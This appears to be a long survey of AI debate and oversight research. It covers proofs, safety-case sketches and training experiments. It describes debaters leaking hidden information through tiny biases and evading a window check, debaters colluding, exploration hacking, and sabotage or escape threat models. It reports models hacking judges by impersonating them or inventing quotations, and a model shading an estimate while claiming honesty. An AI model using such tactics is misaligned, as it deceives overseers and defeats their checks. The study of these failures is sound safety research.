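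Li and colleagues nevertheless call the two frameworks incomparable, because they describe the task differently. Chen and colleagues require an explicit circuit, fixed before the protocol starts, and Alice must carry out the whole computation. In debate, the two sides agree in advance only on how subclaims combine, and can choose the subclaims as they go. In the three-level example with 99 subclaims per split, Alice marks 297 subclaims in each debate, whereas a single prover would need to record all 970,299 answers at the bottom. Goldwasser and Kalai let Alice contribute a proposal, such as a plan, for the program to check. Whatever she proposes, the program must then never return a false "yes" unless a share ε of the answers is wrong.

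Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, as when someone trains an AI system to do something nobody knows how to do. They have not yet tried their protocols on real tasks, and they leave it to experiments to determine which oversight tasks are robust.

### A person as the verifier

In the protocols above, the verifier is an algorithm, and people's answers define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make a fallible person the verifier of claims that are true or false whatever people think. One large language model (LLM) defends a claim, and the person questions it:

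1. The person picks a challenge, and the model supplies the details needed to check it.
2. The person carries out the check. If it fails, the person rejects the claim.
3. If it passes, the evidence, which starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1/q̄. Here q̄ is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check as the person actually performs it.
4. The person accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects if the agreed number of rounds runs out first.

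Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, no matter how the model adapts its answers. Questions asked only for clarification use up rounds but add no evidence.

Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks randomly chosen requirements against the records. If only one of 50 requirements fails, a random check misses it 98% of the time. For δ = 5%, the organizer needs 149 passed checks, while checking the whole list would take only 50. If any false claim would violate at least a fifth of the requirements, 14 passed checks are enough. The method therefore saves work when a false claim would violate a large share of the requirements, which is much the same condition as for the other spot checks.

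The person's mistakes can let a false claim pass a check or make a true claim fail one. Let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, and q the chance that a false claim passes a correct check. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). Suppose q is 80% and the model always answers a true claim's challenges adequately. If c is 99%, the organizer needs 14 checks, and the chance of accepting a true claim is at least 0.99¹⁴, or 87%. If c is 90%, the organizer needs 16 checks, and that minimum drops to 19%.

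The proof needs c to hold in every round, after any earlier exchange and for any answer the model might give. Even a persuasive model facing a tired reviewer must not be able to cause misread checks more often than c allows. Zhang and colleagues leave it to each application to justify a value for c. They ran simulations on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult expert questions, with a second LLM as the verifier. Answers that this verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The simulations involved no people, so they don't measure c for human reviewers.

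## Honest winners with other aims: what the choice of true arguments can carry

The protocols described so far aim at a correct verdict. But several sound arguments usually support a true claim, and a debater may choose among them for reasons the judge doesn't know. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of the Australian research agency CSIRO, studies how a debater can use this freedom. In their example, Alice must show that a bridge is unsafe. Several pieces of evidence would prove it, and she picks the ones that hint at neglected maintenance. Her statements are true and the verdict is right, but the judge also forms a view about who is to blame, which the debate was not about.

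Holland and colleagues describe Alice's aims with two scores. The task objective Φ is what the developers mean to reward, in this case 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. The latent objective Ψ measures some other effect of the debate that she cares about. She maximizes

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is at least 0 and says how much the hidden aim matters to her. A strategy is admissible if it wins with at least some required probability γ. The threat is an Alice who looks through the admissible strategies for the one that best serves Ψ.

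Suppose γ is 60%. One strategy wins 67% of the time but doesn't advance her hidden aim, and another wins 66% of the time and advances it a lot. Both are admissible, and she prefers the second if the hidden gain is worth more to her than the lost percentage point in win rate. A penalty for inaccurate statements may not be enough either, because the hidden gain can outweigh it.

### Measuring what an argument gives away

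Holland and colleagues work out one latent objective in detail, which is to pass on information about a hidden variable Q. In the bridge example, Q says whether neglect caused the damage. Let X be the question under debate and V everything the judge can see of the exchange. The leakage is the mutual information

I(Q; V | X) = H(Q | X) − H(Q | V, X).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about Q before the debate and subtracts what is left after it. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit at even odds and 0.81 bits at 75 to 25.

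An example in the paper's appendix about searching a list applies well to the bridge. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 inspection photographs, and four of them show cracks, each of which proves the bridge unsafe. Half of the photographs show parts that a maintenance crew should have serviced. If neglect caused the damage, three of the four cracks are in those parts; otherwise, only one is. A program opens photographs at random until it finds a crack. This takes 250 tries on average in both cases, so the length of the search is not evidence of neglect or its absence. But the crack it finds is in a serviced part with probability 3/4 if there was neglect and 1/4 if there wasn't. A reader who initially thought neglect was 50% likely moves to 75% or 25%, and the leakage is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

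Nobody in this example is trying to leak anything, but Alice could do so by changing how the program searches. Suppose each half of the archive contains two of the cracks, and she wants to send a reader a yes or no about something else. For "yes" she has the program look in the first half 60% of the time, and for "no" 40% of the time. The program still returns a real crack, but which half it comes from leaks 0.029 bits. If she uses 70% and 30% instead, it leaks 0.119 bits. Doubling the tilt away from 50% roughly quadruples the leakage, so a small tilt leaks very little unless Alice can repeat it many times.

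### Biases too small to dispute

Doubly-efficient debate gives Alice many repetitions. In the version for people who disagree, she reports at each step the probability that the next entry is "yes", and Bob can dispute a figure only if it is off by more than a tolerance. Holland and colleagues have Alice add a small amount Δ to every figure if Q is +1 and subtract it if Q is −1.

They prove that the verdict hardly changes if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's precision setting. With d = 150, the smallest value the protocol allows, this limit is 1/2,400. If the program would say "yes" two thirds of the time, a biased Alice facing an honest Bob still wins between 65% and 68% of the time. Over T steps, meanwhile, the leakage is at least of the order of

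H(Q | X) × min(1, Δ²T).

It grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the bias, until little uncertainty about Q remains. The proof assumes that the chance of a "yes" at every step is between 1% and 99%, because Alice can't bias a step whose answer is certain.

If Δ is 1/2,500, or 0.04 percentage points, and the honest figure is 50% at every step, then in a debate of a million steps Alice produces about 500,400 "yes" entries for one value of Q and 499,600 for the other. Chance moves the count by about 500 either way. A reader who checks whether the count is above or below 500,000 guesses Q correctly 79% of the time. This accuracy is only 53% with 10,000 steps, but 98% with 6.25 million.

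An objection from Bob can reveal Q immediately, because the judge then sees Alice's exact figure. Suppose she estimates each probability from 1,000 samples, so an honest figure has three decimals, and then adds or subtracts 0.0003. An honest 0.750 becomes 0.7503 if Q is +1 and 0.7497 if Q is −1. Rounding the figures would close this channel, and Holland and colleagues list coarser reports among the design changes worth studying.

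It matters who reads the debate. Holland and colleagues count the whole text of an undisputed debate as visible to the judge, but the protocol exists so that people don't have to read it. The reader also has to know the honest probability at each step to notice a tilt of 0.04 points, and no human judge would notice it. The more plausible reader is another AI system with access to stored transcripts, perhaps a later copy of Alice. Holland and colleagues warn about transcripts that developers keep for audits or reuse.

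### Checking a run of steps at once

The proposed remedy lets Bob object to a pattern as well as to a single figure:

1. Bob may claim that Alice's figures over the last W steps lean consistently to one side.
2. The judge polls people again on all W steps.
3. The judge adds up the differences between Alice's figures and the polls, keeping their signs, so that honest errors mostly cancel.
4. Alice loses if the total is at least √W/(4d) in either direction. Otherwise Bob loses.

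With this rule, an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. An Alice whose constant bias is 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one debate in 150. W has to be 278 to catch the bias of 1/2,500.

With the paper's constants, polling 278 steps takes about 12.3 billion human answers, compared with 19.9 million for an objection to one step. Better constants would greatly reduce the figure, but any poll needs on the order of 1/Δ² answers, here 6.25 million, to detect a bias of Δ. A reader needs about as many transcript entries to decode the bias. A judge who wanted to catch every constant bias large enough to reveal Q over a whole debate would therefore need roughly as many human answers as the program has steps, which the protocol was meant to avoid. The judge polls only when Bob objects, though, so the threat of a check may be enough to deter Alice.

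The check is also easy to get around. Alice can add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones when Q is +1, and do the reverse when Q is −1. Her biases then cancel in any window, but a reader who knows the pattern learns just as much as before. Holland and colleagues say that the check limits the strategy they study but does not make transcripts confidential.

### Whether an opponent would object

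Without the new rule, Bob would lose if he objected to a small bias. The sliding window changes his incentives because Alice can now lose if her figures are persistently biased. This is possible because the polls define what an unbiased figure would be.

No poll establishes which choice of evidence is unbiased. When a length limit lets Alice hide facts that count against her claim, Bob gains by showing them. In the bridge example, however, the evidence she leaves out is other cracks, which support her claim. Bob could correct the impression of neglect by showing a crack in a part that nobody was supposed to service, but that would give the judge more evidence that the bridge is unsafe. If his reward depends only on the verdict, he does better to say nothing about her framing.

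Bob may even welcome it. Kovařík argues in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that debate needs fully opposed rewards, since any interest the debaters share gives them a reason to leave flaws unmentioned. Suppose that pointing out a flaw would raise Bob's chance of winning by 5% but also carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Bob would point it out if confusion led to a draw, but not if it made both debaters lose. Kovařík was warning about changes to the scoring rules, but a shared hidden aim has the same effect even when the rules stay the same. If Alice maximizes Φ + λΨ and Bob, a copy of the same model, maximizes −Φ + λΨ, their payoffs sum to 2λΨ, so they compete over the verdict but both gain from raising Ψ.

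Developers could reward Bob for exposing slanted selection. A reader of *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute on a closely related problem, thought that an opponent's criticism would help if people could recognize the problem once someone explained it, and if real complaints did better than invented ones. The second condition is hard to meet here because every argument leaves something out, so Bob could make the same complaint about an Alice who chose her evidence at random.

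The model also assumes that the judge decides by a fixed test, so nothing else in the transcript can affect who wins. A human judge might be less strict. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Collman imagines a debate about 2 + 2 in which Alice says "4" and Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, then argues that rewarding him would do the most good. A judge who cares about consequences might give him the win. One commenter replied that the judge could use Bob's information and still declare "4" the correct answer. But Collman argues that the judge may want to train the system to offer more such information. If judges do this, a debater can win *because of* the extra content, and the task objective and latent objective are no longer distinct. Collman thinks that allowing only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers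 would remove most of the problem in practice. Debaters could still choose their arguments for those answers, as Alice does in the bridge example.

### Information and distortion

Mutual information is a natural measure of a secret signal but a poor measure of slanted persuasion. In the earlier example of the archive with four cracks, at least one crack is in a serviced part whatever the cause. If Alice always shows a crack in a serviced part, what the judge sees doesn't depend on whether there was neglect, so the leakage is zero. But a judge who thinks she picked the crack at random will move from 50% to 75% in favour of neglect, even if there was none. The honest random search leaks 0.19 bits but doesn't mislead the judge.

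Holland and colleagues mention in a footnote that the latent objective could be defined as how close the judge's final belief is to a belief Alice wants the judge to hold. They don't analyse this version, which would require a model of how the judge reasons, because a judge who knew Alice's habit would stay at 50%. Their theorems therefore cover covert signalling, while the bridge example that motivates them is mostly about persuasion.

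*Unexploitable search* asks instead how much Alice *could* encode in her choice of answer. A limit on this would restrain persuasion too, since an Alice who has no control over which crack appears cannot favour one. The post proposes a game to make her choices unpredictable:

1. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers as bad.
2. Alice gives her answer, and she wins if the test doesn't label it bad.
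3. If the test does label it bad, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and passes.

If Alice always shows the same photograph, Bob can choose a test that rejects it, show another crack and win every time. If she picks at random among the four, she wins at least one game in four whatever test he chooses, and no other strategy guarantees her more. When the players have unlimited computing power, the equilibrium is to choose uniformly among all high-scoring answers. The post leaves open whether the game works when their computing power is limited.

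Even then, the stated goal is only to reduce the chance of a harmful answer to one half, and this assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it that scores about as well. A commenter objected that Bob could use reversed tests, which label harmless answers as bad, to push an otherwise well-behaved Alice into giving harmful answers half the time. The reply was that the game should at least make it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden aim across many questions, which may be enough when no single answer can do much damage.

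Holland and colleagues trained no debaters, so their result shows what the rules of one protocol permit. Some evidence suggests that models use this kind of freedom. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would benefit from any estimate up to 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly stating that it was giving its honest best estimate. In another test, a user asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a tool for making random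 choices. This casts doubt on any remedy that relies on a model to randomize.

The biases were often small and varied between models, and the models answered without an opponent to challenge them. Betley and colleagues could detect the bias only by comparing many answers to prompts that differed in one detail, such as which side of the threshold helped the good cause. Bob can't make that comparison because he sees a single debate, but developers could by running the same debate many times with only that detail changed.

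## The 2025 safety case sketch: what training and human judges must supply

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play well and that the judge's answers count as correct. Developers who want to use a system trained with debate must show that their own debaters and judges come close enough to that ideal. They could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute outline one for a system that doesn't exist yet. They wrote it with prover-estimator debate in mind, a month before that protocol appeared. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

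### The setting and the four claims

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman language model for AI research. One copy answers the staff's questions and can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send this second copy a research question, and it works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and staff then reset the datacentre. The questions don't involve value judgements.

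The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data or hiding bugs. It might also smuggle out malicious code or escape from the datacentre, but Buhl and colleagues develop only the argument about sabotage.

The company trains the model through debate and keeps doing so while the model is in use. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and developers regularly retrain the model on the results. A version of the model also learns to debate whether a finished paper contains false claims, and staff use the paper only if it passes several such debates.

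| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The system has become good at the debate game | A proof that efficient players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that no better moves remain untried | Nobody knows how to get the last of these |
| A system that plays well is mostly honest | A proof that debate matches a full human evaluation, and tests of human judges | Mistakes that judges share, and fragile arguments |
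| It stays honest in use | Evidence that retraining is frequent and works properly | Retraining may come too late if one error is enough |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent might interfere with the safeguards |

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns an equilibrium and does not cover whether training reaches one. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that it would. Computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Turning a model's rules of thumb into step-by-step arguments might also require enormous trees of claims.

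Training can stop improving long before the debaters reach the equilibrium. Suppose Alice has learned to misreport a certain kind of statistic. Bob could catch her by recalculating it, but he tries this in only one debate in a million. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 90% chance that he never does. Training can't reinforce a move Bob never makes, so the rewards level off just as they would if both debaters were playing perfectly.

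Here, Bob misses the winning move by accident, whereas in exploration hacking a model deliberately avoids trying behaviour that training would reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that this is a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models, and warn that it could undermine safety cases based on debate.

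Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards from moves they haven't tried. The guarantee would also help against collusion. If Bob keeps quiet about a flaw to help Alice, he gives up the reward for pointing it out, and developers would only have to show that he is giving up reward, not why. But this works only if judges reward him for exposing real flaws, so the first claim in the table is of little use without the second.

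Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting such a guarantee. Developers could hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she hadn't been avoiding better strategies, but her reward would also hold steady if Bob was still holding back. Developers could also have a model they trust write many replies and pick the best one. If it beats Bob's usual reply, Bob has probably missed something he could have found. This test can't detect moves that the trusted model also misses. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need new methods for examining the model's internals.

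UK AISI also posted the sketch on a forum, where one reader thought that developers could handle some cases of exploration hacking, but that guaranteeing against every case would be almost as hard as alignment. The reader gave the example of a 20-letter password that the model knows and people can check. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so training would never find it by chance. A guarantee that covered such secrets would have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can verify. The reader also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would leave developers unsure when to stop.

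### What Bob has to know

Bob may try everything he can think of and still lose if Alice knows something he doesn't. Gurkenglas raised this problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. In the earlier example with ten subclaims, Bob gave each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice gained nothing on average because she didn't know which one was false.

If she knows which one is false, she can pick it, say that 90% is too high and gain 0.9 every time. This is much more than the small margin the theorem guarantees her for honesty, so she has an incentive to plant a flaw that only she can find.

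Irving answered that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. Gurkenglas replied that the post didn't mention this condition, and Irving acknowledged that the researchers had taken it for granted for years. Using the same model for both debaters may not be enough to meet it. In the imagined datacentre, the agent might run 50 experiments, see 49 fail and write up only the one that worked. A second copy of the model that read only the paper wouldn't know about the other 49. To follow Irving's suggestion that Bob see what Alice is working from, developers would have to give him the records of all 50 experiments.

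### Mistakes that judges share

The claim that good play leads to honesty has two parts. Buhl and colleagues imagine a full evaluation that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each path through the tree, which would be far too large to run in practice. Developers first need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this evaluation, which the theorems address. They also need to show that those answers are mostly true, which no theorem about the protocol can establish.

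Some truths, especially those that depend on research taste, may have no convincing step-by-step argument. Buhl and colleagues also note that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does not stop Alice from changing the meaning of a word between subclaims. They expect an AI model to simulate most of the human judgments, so people's answers must be close enough to the truth, and the model's answers must be close enough to people's.

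Buhl and colleagues worry less about random mistakes than systematic ones, because random mistakes should cancel out over many debates. Suppose each judge is wrong about a claim 20% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 25 judges is wrong only about once in 2,700 claims. But suppose the judges' only mistake is to reject true claims that sound negative, which make up 20% of all claims. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but so is the majority, however many judges vote. If Alice can choose only such claims, the judges will be wrong every time.

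As Charlie Steiner objected, Alice can also use such a bias to trap Bob, because she writes and picks the subclaims. Suppose one subclaim is that a treatment fails in 30% of patients, and another is that it works in 70%. The two mean the same thing, but judges accept the first 10% of the time and the second 90%. If Bob gives both the same probability, he will be at least 40 points away from the judges' acceptance rate on one of them, and Alice can pick that one. If he gives 10% and 90% to match the judges, he contradicts himself.

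Irving had replied that such a bias can spoil even the full evaluation. He was particularly concerned about AI systems doing safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. Buhl and colleagues limited their sketch to AI research partly because they expected people to have fewer consistent biases there, but Irving's example suggests that a company's staff may be least reliable when judging whether their own safety methods work.

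### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a protocol that can cope with human mistakes when nobody knows where they are. He assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, and gives Bob the power to overrule them:

1. The debaters receive the main question, and the system saves a copy of Bob.
2. The copy says, for any question a human might have to answer, whether Bob would reject the human's answer.
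3. The judge tries the copy on randomly drawn questions to check that it rejects no more than a share ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question that the copy would reject, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would still hold whichever ε share of the answers were wrong. Saving a copy, as in cross-examination, stops Bob from deciding what to reject as the debate goes along. Irving leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited. The copy might also have to work out a great deal in advance.

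The effect of ε depends on which questions count towards it. Suppose people might be asked a million different questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 10,000 answers. If Alice's claim rests on 99 papers, he can reject the human answers about all of them, and she loses even if every paper supports her. Wei Dai made this objection in a comment, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops. The answers that matter to any one program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can reject them all.

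Developers could instead count only the questions that debates reach. If those were just the 99 questions about the papers, a limit of 1% would not let Bob reject any of them. But developers would then have to assume that people are right about 99% of the questions that debates reach. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people often get wrong, which is why Irving warns that good human performance on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe.

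Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggested giving teams of experts more time on a sample of questions and comparing their answers with the usual answers. This wouldn't reveal biases that the experts share. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. He conceded that this sets ε by what still allows useful work, not by what is safe.

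Trial debates could supply some evidence about judges, but success with today's models may not last. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier results on simple oversight protocols and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

### How many errors the setting can bear

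Even if all this works, the system will make some mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a 12-hour run and 2% of its actions are bad, so an average run contains four bad actions. If one bad action is enough to cause a disaster and the errors are independent, the chance of a disaster in a run is 98%. If a disaster takes 20 bad actions, the chance is about 5 in a billion.

A scheming agent would choose when to make its errors. It could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take 20 bad actions in the fifth, which still averages four per run. A 2% error rate alone would therefore allow the agent to sabotage a fifth of its runs, so developers would also need to limit how far errors can cluster. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors might be coordinated and as harmful as possible. They rely on frequent retraining to limit the harm the agent can do within a run,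 and on resetting the datacentre to prevent it from coordinating across runs.

Retraining reduces the harm from changes in the agent's behaviour, but it can't remove errors that the judges reward. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total harm of the order of

L × (k√T + εT),

where L is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, counted here in decisions, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is now the agent's error rate. If k is 10 and ε is 2%, then over a million decisions the first term is 10,000 and the second is 20,000. Over 100 million decisions, they are 100,000 and 2 million. The longer the company uses the system, the more the errors that debate never catches account for the possible harm.

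The extra debates on each finished paper have the same weakness. If each debate independently has a 10% chance of missing a false claim, there is only a 0.1% chance that three debates all miss it. But if they miss it because of a bias the judges share, a hundred debates may miss it too.

A reader doubted that the setting would be low-stakes, and a reply on behalf of the project agreed that this assumption was the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade staff to drop the safeguards or tamper with its own retraining inside the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues had spent less time on the assumption because they hope eventually to cover settings where a single error can be disastrous. One idea is to debate several candidate actions before the system takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

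### Later criticism

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while the AI versions mostly justify a finished system at deployment. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which starts with the design of the training and continues training during use. But the sketch's hazard analysis is thin, since it works through only one of three threats.

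Three of the sketch's four authors have since questioned the use they had imagined for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Splitting an assessment into smaller questions may not help enough, because some of those questions still call for judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

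Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, all ten will be wrong 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. They propose testing new protocols on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, so that researchers can check whether a protocol leads the non-experts to the right answers.

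## Experiments: do debates with real models bear the theory out?

Researchers can run debates on questions whose answers they already know and see whether the right side wins. Most such experiments leave out the splitting of claims, which much of the theory is about. Guan and Hou (2026) included it in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. They trained language models to play a version of this protocol, but neither debater learned to play it.

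### A prover and an estimator that did not learn

The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice claims that one option is correct, and the debate then moves down through her subclaims. A larger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) checks the last subclaim several times and takes the majority answer. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters.

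Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou updated Bob every iteration using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a Bob who always says 50% scores 0.25. They updated Alice by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, following the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to give Bob several updates for each of Alice's.

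Bob's score fluctuated throughout training without improving steadily, and his accuracy stayed near 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she barely changed from her starting model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob put every probability near 50%.

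Guan and Hou claim in their abstract that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies, which either exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Bob's 50% guesses fit the second description. But Alice can't have learned to exploit Bob, because she hardly changed during training. She was updated only once every five iterations, about 20 times in total, and Guan and Hou think she would have behaved much the same if she had been frozen.

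Guan and Hou also describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate in which Bob picks the subclaim. They don't report results for either baseline or how often the trained system chose the right answer, so we can't tell whether prover-estimator debate did worse than the alternatives.

### The game in the experiment and the game in the theorem

Guan and Hou trained Bob directly on the larger model's labels for the subclaims, rather than on the zero-sum reward of the published protocol. Nobody could supply such labels for the subclaims of an obfuscated argument. Bob failed at an ordinary supervised task, predicting whether statements about a long passage were true, so his failure is not evidence about the debate's incentives.

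Alice's reward also differed, encouraging her to find subclaims that Bob had misjudged and to reach correct final answers. Brown-Cohen and Irving had said that a literal implementation of their protocol might be too restrictive, and they listed the properties that experimenters should try to keep, including a reward in each round for catching Bob in an inconsistency. Guan and Hou mention neither this reward nor stakes that grow from round to round.

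Guan and Hou also overstate the guarantees. They say that if Bob is well calibrated, an honest Alice has a positive expected reward and a dishonest Alice has a negative one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's expected reward close to zero. He can't push it below zero, because her opening reward is never negative and she can then say "about right" in every round and score nothing. An Alice who kept losing in that game could therefore stop her losses by always saying "about right". Either Guan and Hou's Alice never found this strategy or their game didn't offer it.

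Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training produces, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. But they also list small models, little computing power and shallow trees as limitations that probably contributed to it. Evidence of a mismatch would be a run in which the debaters learned to earn more reward while their answers failed to improve, but in this experiment the rewards didn't rise either. The experiment shows that small models did not learn this version of the game in a short training run. The broader worry, that training may never reach the equilibrium, was already a gap in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues.

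The experiment could not have detected an obfuscated argument. The trees were shallow, ordinary readers can answer the questions, and nobody planted hidden flaws or measured whether Alice was hiding any. Guan and Hou acknowledge this and leave such a test for future work.

### Debate training that worked in a simpler game

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a much stronger model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a game without splitting. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is correct. The same model plays both Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

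They compared this with training Alice alone on the judge's verdicts. In that case, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. For example, less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge.

With Bob in the game, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Her peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

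These results support some of the hopes Irving and colleagues had for debate in 2018. They had feared a cycle in which debaters forget how to refute lies, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of it when they played versions of Alice and Bob from nearby stages of training against each other. Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

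But debate worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob bluffed even within the limits, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrain them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier problems, in which Alice became more accurate but Bob exploited the judge with spurious objections.

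The theorems assume that the judge's answers count as correct, and in these experiments that assumption caused problems well before any obfuscated argument could. If Alice had written a wrong solution whose flaw Bob couldn't find, it would have been recorded as just another mistaken verdict. In a side experiment, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when trained on the true answers, but he made slow progress when he had to convince the judge. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument also knows more than it can get across. Here, however, Kenton and colleagues suspect that Bob struggled because the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent, not because the flaws were hard to find.

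### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Some of the benefit of debate may come from giving the judge a second opinion. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined this without training any debaters. A proposer attempts a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

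The table shows the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often, in a reviewed set of correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem on its own.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
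| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and the first gain shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge is given a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

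Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show whether each one matters.

Replies after the first criticism made no measurable difference, although in the theory the later rounds narrow a large dispute to something the judge can check. The tasks probably explain the discrepancy. A program is wrong if it fails on a single input, so a critic who finds such an input has already given the judge something small to check.

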